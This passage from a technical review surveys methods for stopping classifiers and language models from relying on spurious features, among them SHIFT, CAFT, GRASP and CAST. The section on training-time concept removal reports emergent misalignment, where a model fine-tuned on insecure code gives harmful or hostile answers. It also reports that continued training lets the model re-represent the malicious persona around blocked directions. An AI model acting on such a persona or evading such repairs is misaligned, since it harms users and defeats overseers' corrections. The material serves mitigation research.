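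A second substitute is the model's own mistakes. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with a weight on each held-out example proportional to

$$\beta_{y}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p},$$

where $\beta_y$ corrects for class size and $\hat p$ is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $\hat p = 0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one at $\hat p = 0.9$. Hill and colleagues attribute AFR's success to the same implicit group balancing. But someone still has to choose $\gamma$, and the best choice depends on worst-group accuracy.

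SELF, the other method from LaBonte and colleagues, fine-tunes the last layer on held-out examples where the final model disagrees with an early-stopped version of itself. It can work with as few as 20 class labels from the held-out data. It needs group labels only for model selection, and LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of the usual number is enough.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses no group labels for either purpose. It compares held-out examples that the model correctly assigns to a class with examples from other classes that the model wrongly assigns to that class. It learns a projection of the features that preserves the shared prediction, assuming that what the two sets have in common is a shortcut. It then refits the last layer to classify the examples well but perform badly on the projected features alone. But two kinds of bird may share a prediction because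 they look alike, and the projection would then contain part of the intended feature. In the paper's tests, even a random projection helped somewhat, so the gain doesn't come entirely from finding the right shortcut.

Zheng and colleagues select a model by its accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst group. This can easily fail on CelebA, where men are only 6% of the blond people in the validation set. A model that is right on 95% of blond women and 40% of blond men has an accuracy of 91.7% on the blond class. A model that is right on 90% of blond women and 85% of blond men has 89.7%, so the criterion selects the first model.

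Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assume that the spurious feature is the stronger one. In the linear model that Puli and colleagues also used, an input contains a spurious part of size $B$ and an intended part of size 1. If the spurious part matches the label with probability $\rho$, the counterexamples lie closer to the centre of the wrong class whenever

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1 .$$

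This requires $B$ to be above 1.05 at $\rho = 0.95$ and above 2.2 at $\rho = 0.6$. Their method, NSF, splits each class by which centre is closer and averages the two groups with equal weight. It then learns to shrink the features that keep examples away from this average, and retrains the classifier. The condition resembles the ones under which a network learns the spurious feature first, so NSF would probably fail in many of the same cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for weaker biases.

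The table gives the worst-group accuracy that each paper reports for its own method, with DFR for comparison.

| Method | Substitute for group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced refitting | Equal class sizes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| SELF | Disagreement with an earlier model | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | Features shared by confused classes | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% |
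| NSF | Distance from class centres | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| DFR | None (uses group labels) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The methods score almost the same on Waterbirds, where much of their performance comes from the validation set. On CelebA, where the validation set contributes less, group labels still improve results by at least 4 points.

*Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling* (Shen and Zhao, 2025) uses memorization to estimate how likely the spurious feature is to match each training example's label. It overfits one model to the training data and another to the validation data, then compares the probabilities they give that label. If the first model gives a memorized counterexample's label a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05, the estimated chance of a match is proportional to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. For an aligned example on which the models agree, the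 ratio is close to 1. The method gives more weight to examples with low ratios. It assumes that the training and validation data have the same distribution, and that the spurious feature is evenly distributed within each class of the test data.

The method in Kumar (2026), *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, needs only one trained model and no choice of stopping time. It slightly changes each training input and records whether the prediction flips. Flips are far more common for counterexamples, because the network fitted them one by one instead of by a common rule. Using these flips to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. But a network also memorizes mislabelled examples, so their predictions would probably flip easily too.

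Comparisons between papers need care because the papers differ in how they treat validation group labels. Li and colleagues list JTT as using no such labels, although the scores they quote for it came from tuning with them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies JTT and DFR as methods that need these labels, and tunes its own method on a pseudo worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses true worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, including those that train without group labels.

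### Time, place and other metadata

Metadata can replace group labels when the spurious correlation varies with something that people routinely record, such as the date or location of a photograph. Lin and colleagues proposed ZIN, which infers environments from such metadata, as a remedy for the impossibility they had proved. Let $Z$ be the metadata, $\Phi$ the selected features and $\omega$ a classifier for all the data. A function $\rho(Z)$ divides the examples among $K$ environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted only to environment $k$. The objective is

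$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the loss on all the data and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ the part of it from environment $k$. The bracket measures how much a classifier gains by specializing in one environment. ZIN searches for the division of the metadata that makes this gain largest, and for features on which there is nothing to gain.

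In the shape-and-colour example, suppose shape is the intended feature and the two environments are two years. Shape alone leaves an average uncertainty of 0.81 bits about the label, and shape with colour leaves 0.51 bits. Specializing by year reduces the 0.51 by only 0.012 bits, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 24 before shape alone scores better on the objective. The penalty for an unstable feature can therefore be tiny compared with the feature's contribution to prediction.

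ZIN identifies the invariant features if two conditions and some technical assumptions hold. First, once the invariant features are known, no division of the data based on the metadata gives any more information about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, at least one such division produces groups in which the feature's relation to the label differs. Both conditions are also necessary, because ZIN drops some of the invariant features if the first fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proofs cover selecting from a list of features and some linear cases, but not deep networks that learn their own features.

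The first condition rules out metadata that directly causes the label or results from it. It also rules out dividing the examples by their labels, or assigning each example freely, as EIIL does. The second condition rules out fully confounded data. If every professor in the biographies is male in every year and country, gender predicts the label perfectly however the data is divided, and the penalty for using it is always zero.

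On simulated data designed to meet both conditions, ZIN did almost as well as IRM with the true environments. Using only the time of each example, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 75.4% and 85.4% at two levels of reliability of the intended feature. IRM scored 75.7% and 85.5%, and EIIL scored 49.2% and 16.8%.

Results on real data were mostly positive, though the gains were smaller. For house prices, using the year of construction as metadata reduced the error in the worst test period from 0.67 under ordinary training to 0.48. On land cover, accuracy on the unseen continent rose from 58.3% to 66.1% with location as metadata, but only to 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition.

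They also trained a classifier to detect smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN received annotations such as age and eyeglasses, but not the gender labels. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. This rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which smiling can produce, so the first condition probably didn't hold exactly.

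### Spurious features that nobody has listed

A set balanced for one spurious feature does not protect against another that the team hasn't thought of. Suppose the set contains biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, but all the professors' biographies come from university websites and all the nurses' from hospital websites. A rule that recognizes each website's standard phrases would have a worst-group accuracy of 100% on this set. Tuning would not reject the rule, and refitting the last layer might increase the model's reliance on it, since gender no longer helps predict occupation. *Just Train Twice* acknowledges that practitioners must already know about a spurious correlation to define the groups.

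Methods without group labels have the same problem. If the website also predicts every label in the held-out data, a model that relies on it makes no errors there for SELF or ShortcutProbe to use. Metadata has the advantage that nobody has to name the spurious feature, as the smile experiment shows. But a feature whose relation to the label stays the same across all the recorded times and places still looks invariant.

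Balancing for every suspected feature soon becomes impractical. With two classes and five yes-or-no spurious features, there are 64 groups, and 20 examples in each would require 1,280 examples, many from rare combinations. Delzer and Bender warn that groups this small may no longer be representative, and the smallest group limits the size of all the others.

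## Asking people which internal features are relevant

Someone has to suspect a spurious feature before they can balance a dataset against it. The alternative is to list the internal features a trained model responds to and have a person cross out those irrelevant to the task. The person's judgement then replaces counterexamples as the source of outside information, so this approach can work on a fully confounded training set.

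### Turning a model's activity into readable features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, its *activation*. The individual numbers, or *neurons*, rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of directions that are often easier to interpret:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

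Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, or *internal feature*, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on this token. The constant $b$ is the same for every token, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training penalizes this error and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active at once. On the word "she", a feature for female pronouns might have an activity of 2 while thousands of others stay at zero.

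Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on each layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation. The errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Nobody can read that many features, so they used *attribution*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's predictions. If $m$ is the classifier's loss on a biography, the effect of removing feature $i$ is

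$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

Computing the exact effect, on the left, takes a separate run of the model for every feature. The estimate on the right needs only gradients, and one backward pass computes them for many features at once. If the pronoun feature has an activity of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, removing it would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier depends on it.

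The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the feature is reduced to zero. Marks and colleagues found that this understates the effects of features in the earliest layers, where a model can already recognize a word like "she", so they combined the gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They then summed the results over the tokens of each biography and averaged over biographies. The simple version can also be accurate. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) compared it with exact removal on 30 hospital notes and found a correlation of 0.976 between the two rankings of features.

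### SHIFT on the biographies

Marks and colleagues call their repair method SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming). They applied it to the classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses:

1. They ran attribution on the training biographies, which left 67 internal features with a large enough effect to matter.
2. They read each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. The passages came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including one that promotes female-associated words in women's biographies.
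3. They ablated those 55 features by setting them to zero.
4. They retrained the linear classifier on the same confounded biographies, with the 55 features still switched off.

The last step resembles last-layer retraining but doesn't use a balanced set. The table gives the results on balanced biographies. Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women), so 50% means the classifier doesn't rely on gender.

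| Method | Chosen or trained with balanced data? | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | No | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 internal features | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
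| Training on balanced data | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two accuracy columns also determine the accuracy on counterexamples, which are the female professors and male nurses. If $P$ is profession accuracy and $G$ is gender accuracy, the classifier's accuracy is $P - G + 0.5$ on counterexamples and $P + G - 0.5$ on aligned biographies. The original classifier got 24.5% of the counterexamples and 99.3% of the aligned biographies right. It had learned something about profession, since a pure gender rule would have got every counterexample wrong. Accuracy on counterexamples rose to 84.5% with ablation and 91.1% with retraining.

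The retraining result is the most informative. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so the retrained classifier could have relied on gender again if any usable trace of it remained. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the ablation had removed nearly all the gender information a linear classifier could use.

Concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, scores how closely the model's representation of each biography matches each concept in a named list, then trains a classifier on those scores alone. It also needs no counterexamples, but it did worse than SHIFT on every measure.

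Two of the other comparison methods had an unfair advantage, because Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating the neurons chosen this way still did much worse than SHIFT. The researchers also tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Ablating the features chosen with the balanced set matched SHIFT's profession accuracy, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. Human judgement was therefore at least as good a guide here as gender labels.

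But Marks and colleagues made these judgements themselves, and they had built the dataset around gender. The experiment shows that people can recognize gender features when they expect to find some. It is weaker evidence that someone who didn't suspect a particular cue would notice it in a list of 67 features.

### What the repair takes for granted

SHIFT relies on three assumptions: the model has separate features for the intended and spurious properties, people can interpret those features, and people know which ones are relevant to the task.

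How well features separate concepts depends partly on the quality of the autoencoder. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called *feature absorption*, which arises when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can keep fewer features active by learning one for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". Similarly, a feature for words starting with S may be active on 95% of those words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features activate on those instead.

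Because of absorption, ablating the obvious feature can leave some of the concept behind. If an autoencoder has one feature for "actress" and another for female words other than "actress", ablating only the second leaves a gender cue in the first. Ablating the "actress" feature too would discard information about the person's profession. SHIFT also leaves the error term $\epsilon(x)$ in place, and that term can carry gender information.

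A bigger autoencoder doesn't necessarily help. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstructions became more accurate, but most kinds of autoencoder got worse at removing a spurious correlation. They suspect that concepts had split into finer pieces. Only the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size.

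In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Replacing human raters with a language model is cheaper but adds noise. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's ratings with their own labels for 60 examples. Even after they adjusted the instructions, agreement was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss features that were related to the concept.

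Relevance is easy to judge for gender and profession, but harder for some other tasks. Mu and Chen trained a model to predict from a hospital discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 days. One of the features that most lowered the predicted risk was active on mentions of discharge. Those mentions could reflect a standard phrase in the hospital's template or a doctor's opinion that the patient was well enough to leave. Someone could interpret the feature correctly and still not know which. Mu and Chen acknowledge that features of documentation and workflow may carry valid clinical information, and they recommend that experts review the list of features to suppress.

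Ablation can also increase the bias it is meant to reduce. Shan and Mueller (2026) ablated features in Gemma-2-9B, a larger language model, to reduce demographic stereotypes in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognizing demographics from names, which supports the assumption of separate features. On tasks about education, however, ablating features chosen by attribution increased the overall bias, and ablating features chosen by correlation worked better.

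### Whether outside text supplies hidden counterexamples

SHIFT uses no labelled counterexamples, and Marks and colleagues stress that they used no extra biographies, labelled or unlabelled. But they used general text to train the autoencoders and interpret the features, and that text presumably mentions many male nurses and female professors. In an online discussion, a reader suggested that this makes SHIFT closer to a method with unlabelled shifted data, which is level (b) on the scale of available data, than to one with only a fully confounded training set.

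One of SHIFT's developers replied that the confounded biographies would have been enough to interpret the features. Some features are active only on female pronouns, and a person could see that from the nurses' biographies alone. Those biographies could not rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but the developer considered that hypothesis too strange to take seriously. The developer also conceded that ruling out such hypotheses might be a real problem for larger models and subtler behaviour.

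The reply is convincing for pronouns, but it adds an assumption. Calling the nurse-only hypothesis strange amounts to applying a simplicity prior, this time to explanations of a feature instead of rules for classifying biographies. People can probably judge reliably which explanations are natural for pronouns, but their judgment may be much less reliable for a feature that combines several abstract ideas.

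The reply also covers only how people interpret the features. An autoencoder trained only on the confounded biographies might have separated gender from profession less cleanly. In the later layers, where an activation can reflect a whole sentence, the two would nearly always occur together, and the sparsity penalty would favour a single feature for both. SHIFT needs no counterexamples from its user, but it probably benefits from those in the general text on which the language model and the autoencoder were trained.

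### Deleting the gendered words

The most damaging criticism of the biography experiment is that a much simpler repair works about as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique from 2025, reports two tests. One groups the 55 ablated features by where they occur in the model. Ten are in the *embedding*, the first processing step, where the model looks up each token without regard to its context, so these features can only reflect which token is present.

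The other test deletes pronouns, possessive pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the confounded biographies, then trains an ordinary linear classifier on the remaining text, without using an autoencoder.

| Repair | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablating the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablating the 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
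| Deleting gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Deleting gendered words, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |

Deleting words did as well as SHIFT with retraining, which scored 93.1% and 89.0%. The critique also reports that, after the same deletions, a classifier using only another model's embeddings reached 92.7% profession accuracy. So the task hardly requires a language model or a method for interpreting one.

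This can be consistent with De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that gender gaps remained after they removed names and pronouns. A remaining gap can be small, and they measured gaps across 28 occupations instead of two.

The choice of layer also matters. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier on layer 4, where deleting words reached only 86.5%, almost 7 points below SHIFT with retraining. Layer 1 did better, but comparing the two layers' accuracy on the confounded biographies alone could not have revealed this, since both classifiers could fit the training labels. The comparison between word deletion and SHIFT shows that the biographies are too easy a test, but not that word deletion is always as good as SHIFT.

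Marks agreed with the main criticism and distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats simpler ones. Retraining could have restored the old rule if SHIFT had left enough gender information behind, but it didn't. But word deletion gets similar results, and Marks worried that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to word deletion. If so, it would fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks considered the results without embedding features "very weak evidence" that SHIFT works more generally, and proposed testing both methods on other tasks, such as product reviews.

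Marks also pointed out that SHIFT can reveal a spurious correlation nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which words to delete. This is an important advantage in principle, particularly with fully confounded data. *UNMASK* (2026) also searches for unknown shortcuts in text classifiers, but it screens each candidate cue on training examples that contain the cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If the model still predicts that label, it probably relies on the cue. In the confounded biographies, testing "she" this way would require female professors, and there are none. Nobody has yet shown SHIFT finding an unsuspected cue in the biographies, though, because everyone who has tested it there already knew about gender.

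### Benchmark scores that depend on gender labels

Later benchmarks have turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. A classifier trained on confounded data loses a fixed number of internal features, and the test measures how much of the possible improvement results:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}.$$

The three terms are the accuracies on the intended label after ablation, before ablation, and after training directly on that label. Without retraining, SHIFT's results on the biographies would give a score of $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86.

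These scores are weaker evidence for human judgement than they may appear, because no person or language model decides which features to ablate in *SAEBench*. Karvonen and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the spurious property, such as gender, and ablate the features that contribute most to its predictions. In the confounded biographies, the gender labels are identical to the profession labels, so this classifier can isolate gender only if it is trained on data in which the two differ. The selection therefore depends on these counterexamples, as it did when Marks and colleagues chose features with the balanced set.

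The 2024 benchmark offered this method and one closer to the original. For the second, Karvonen and colleagues took the features with the most effect on the confounded classifier and had a language model select those unrelated to the intended concept. They found that the language model's filter changed the ranking of autoencoders fairly little (a correlation of 0.81). This supports using the quicker version to compare autoencoders, but it doesn't show how well a judge without gender labels would repair a classifier, because two sets of scores can be highly correlated even if one is consistently lower.

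Which property the benchmarks treat as spurious also depends on what the classifier learned. Classifiers built on Pythia-70M mostly relied on gender, but those built on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, mostly relied on profession. For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues therefore ablated profession to improve gender prediction. In the professor and nurse task, this raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) states the rule that the test ablates gender if the classifier starts out less accurate on profession, and ablates profession otherwise.

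This is reasonable for measuring how cleanly an autoencoder separates two concepts, but a team trying to repair a classifier can't switch to whichever property is easier to remove.

In the 2024 benchmark, a single autoencoder of a newer type, applied to one layer of Pythia-70M, reached 90% profession accuracy on the original task, compared with 88% for the whole set of older autoencoders across the model. Better autoencoders can therefore make the repair simpler and slightly more accurate, at least when the right features are known.

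### Removing concepts during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong rule. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025 as a way to keep a language model from learning it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. In CAFT, someone first identifies directions in the model's activity that stand for unwanted concepts. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span those concepts, CAFT replaces each activation $h$ during fine-tuning with

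$$h' = h - V V^\top h .$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, the projection gives $h' = (0, 4)$. It removes any component along the unwanted direction before the next layer, so fine-tuning can't reduce the loss by increasing that component. In confounded data, using either the intended or the spurious feature could reduce the loss. With the projection in place, fine-tuning can reduce it mainly through the intended feature, provided that $V$ covers the spurious feature and little else.

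The directions can come from a sparse autoencoder or from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A person can then examine the candidate directions, much as in SHIFT. Mu and Chen cite CAFT as a way to suppress unintended generalizations such as gender bias. Its best-known test case is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

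Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a spurious correlation. Every training example combines insecure code with the persona of someone hiding malicious intent, so the model learns both. When Betley and colleagues gave the same insecure code an educational purpose, the broad misalignment did not appear. In this test, writing insecure code counts as the intended behaviour and the malicious persona as the spurious one.

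Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original CAFT experiments, not new runs. The misalignment column counts only coherent answers to general questions, and the last column gives the share of vulnerable code on held-out coding prompts.

| Method | How it finds the unwanted direction | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
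|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Not applicable | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | Labelled concepts | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | Labelled concepts | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | Largest change in the weights | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with PCA reduced misalignment eightfold. The autoencoder version, which is closer to SHIFT, reduced it by less than half. Both versions also made the model worse at the fine-tuning task, writing vulnerable code. The model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning, so CAFT kept about 83% of what fine-tuning added with PCA and 88% with the autoencoder. The misalignment rates were low to begin with. The test had 800 answers, so 0.5% is about four answers, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the size of the reduction.

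Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the lost performance to removing too much. The model may have legitimate uses for a concept that the data happen to tie to the task. Their method therefore leaves the concept in the activations and only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix, which has an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. It then starts again from the original model and removes that component from every gradient $g$:

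$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top .$$

No person labels the unwanted concept here. Instead, GRASP assumes that the spurious pattern is consistent across examples and surprising to the original model, while the task is varied. The spurious pattern then produces large gradients that all point the same way, but the task's gradients are smaller and spread over many directions. Under these conditions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that $u$ and $v$ match the spurious directions up to an error that depends mainly on

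$$\frac{2\,\lVert \mu_T \rVert}{\bar\alpha_S \sqrt{r_T}},$$

where $\lVert \mu_T \rVert$ is the strength of the average task gradient, $\bar\alpha_S$ is the strength of the spurious one, and $r_T$ is the number of directions over which the task is spread. With a task gradient a tenth as strong as the spurious one, spread over 25 directions, this error is 0.04. More data doesn't reduce it.

The professor and nurse biographies probably wouldn't meet these conditions. A language model trained on general text already associates nurses with women, so it would largely predict the correlation before fine-tuning, and telling two professions apart is not a very varied task. The largest change in the weights might then reflect profession, in which case GRASP would suppress the intended feature. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction and judging whether it is worth removing, so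 the method again relies on human judgement.

Another comparison in the same paper, which bears on how CAFT fails, replaced the direction GRASP finds in the weights with a labelled one. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the model finding other directions in which to represent the persona. This is a problem for any repair that blocks a fixed list of directions, because continued training rewards finding a way around it.

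They also tried projecting activations as CAFT does, but with directions found by GRASP. On a smaller model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the projection reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP reduced them to 0.5%. In another test, they fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, most of it from right-leaning posts, which raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics by 0.137. The projection reduced this rise only to 0.123, while GRASP reduced it to 0.061. These results suggest that CAFT is sensitive to which directions it removes, though they are not a fair test of CAFT with well-chosen concepts.

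Whether ablation has to happen during training seems to depend on the case. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model trained on text that warned against certain content produced that content. Switching off four related features in the finished model left the rate at 88%, but fine-tuning with the features switched off reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper attributes the failure of the first method to other pathways that made up for the missing features. In the medical advice test, by contrast, ablating one direction in the finished model cut misaligned answers to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 general questions and followed its medical training much less closely. SHIFT may have succeeded without retraining partly because its classifier is linear and has few alternative pathways.

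### Hospital notes and the word-deletion baseline

Mu and Chen's study of hospital notes also tests ablation during fine-tuning, and it includes the kind of simple comparison that the biography experiment lacked. Their method, CAST, targets formatting, templates and other traces of how staff write notes. A language model reads ten passages for each feature and labels the feature. CAST suppresses a feature only if it is labeled an artifact unrelated to mortality in all three separate runs. It then subtracts those features from the activations while the later layers train.

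The language model's three runs agreed fairly well, with scores for artifacts between 0.75 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these scores only measure consistency. The model could have made the same mistake in all three runs, and no clinician checked the labels.

For comparison, Mu and Chen deleted the visible artifacts from the notes and fine-tuned the same network normally. With one network, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.231 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks rare positive cases, while deletion scored 0.245 and CAST scored 0.246. CAST did better than deletion on F1 (0.296 against 0.247), which combines the share of deaths the model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. With a second network that reads longer notes, deletion and one version of CAST both had an F1 of 0.304, compared with 0.203 for ordinary fine-tuning. The advantages of deletion and CAST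 both varied across networks and layers, so internal features have at most a modest lead over editing the text.

Mu and Chen also suppressed equal numbers of artifact features and mortality features. Suppressing artifact features improved the predictions and suppressing mortality features made them worse, so the labels do carry information about which features are useful for prediction.

However, all the notes came from one hospital system, and the test notes resembled the training notes. A strictly spurious feature improves predictions on such data, so removing one should reduce accuracy or leave it about the same. If accuracy rises instead, the suppressed features were probably adding noise or encouraging the network to memorize its training notes. Testing whether CAST also reduces reliance on artifacts that do predict mortality in the original hospital system would require notes from a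 hospital with different templates.

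## Checking a repair without a shifted test set

Held-out examples from the confounded biographies are also all male professors and female nurses, so you can't tell from accuracy on them which rule a repaired classifier uses. Lee and colleagues generalize the problem by considering all rules whose error on training-like data is at most $\varepsilon$. Two such rules can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most $2\varepsilon$ of the data. If each has a 1% error rate, they agree on at least 98% of such data, and holding out more of it doesn't help.

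High accuracy can also hide a large shortcut. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to judge how the second sentence relates to the first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a classifier that scored 89.4%. The same network trained on only the second sentence scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The second sentence alone was therefore enough to get about half of the gain over guessing, though the scores don't show how much the full classifier relied on this shortcut.

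Four checks remain without a shifted test set. Planting a known cue and swapping the roles of two features test the repair method. Comparing opposite repairs, which requires new inputs and a few labels, and editing inputs, which requires a suspected feature to edit, test the repaired model itself.

### Planting a known cue

An experimenter can add an artificial spurious feature to the training data, train and repair a model, and measure how much the model still relies on that feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did the planting and measuring with X-rays of hands, where the task was to estimate a patient's age group. They pasted a hospital tag onto the images of one age group. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. For a cue $c$ planted in class $j$, they define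 a spurious score on inputs $x$ that lack the cue:

$$\Pr\big[\,f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big].$$

The score is how often adding the cue changes the model's answer to $j$. A model counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. A successful repair should bring the score down from above 0.85 to below 0.1.

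Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, planted a colourful patch in every benign image of a skin-lesion dataset and in none of the malignant ones. They then tested two repairs, with these average accuracies:

| Model | Patch on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patch on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for using the patch's presence | 92% | 77% | 41% |
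| Penalty for using its presence or absence | 89% | 81% | 59% |

Accuracy on training-like data ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. The column without patches is misleading too. The first repair scored 77% there, close to the 81% of a model trained without any patches, but it correctly classified only 17% of malignant images with a patch. It no longer treated a patch as evidence of a benign lesion, but it still treated a missing patch as evidence of a malignant one.

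The last column suggests that the second repair only reduced the bias, although Hesse and colleagues conclude from the 81% that it removed the bias. The repaired model still lost 30 points when the patch moved from benign to malignant images, whereas a model that ignored the patch would score about the same in both cases.

If a method fails to remove a planted cue, that is strong evidence against it. Success is weaker evidence, because the real spurious feature, like the more complex ones that Qiu and colleagues tested, may be harder to remove than a bright patch. So it makes sense to plant several cues, including a faint one and one that appears in only a small share of the images. Even removing all of them doesn't show that the method also removed the cue originally in the data.

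### Swapping the roles of two features

The next check is to repair a model twice, treating a different feature as the intended one each time. Lin and colleagues did this with shape and colour, and each method that used no environment labels did well with only one of the two as the intended feature.

With fully confounded data, most of this check can be done without running the method. A method that uses only the biographies and their labels can't work for both a team that wants a profession detector and one that wants a gender detector, because both teams would give it the same inputs. The check is to identify which inputs would change if the intended feature changed. In SHIFT, a person would ablate different internal features, and in last-layer retraining, the balanced set would have different labels. If no input would change, any success comes from the method's built-in tendency to favor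 the intended feature.

Such a method can still be useful, because its preference may suit the task. But then the evidence for the repair has to come from a reason to expect the spurious feature to be, for example, the simpler one. A method that passes in both directions uses the outside information it receives, though that information may be wrong.

### Comparing repairs with opposite assumptions

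Suppose one repair assumes that the spurious feature is simpler than the intended one, and another assumes the opposite. If the two repaired models agree on nearly all the inputs expected in use, the choice between them matters little for those inputs, although both models could make the same mistake. If they disagree, the inputs on which they differ are the ones worth labelling.

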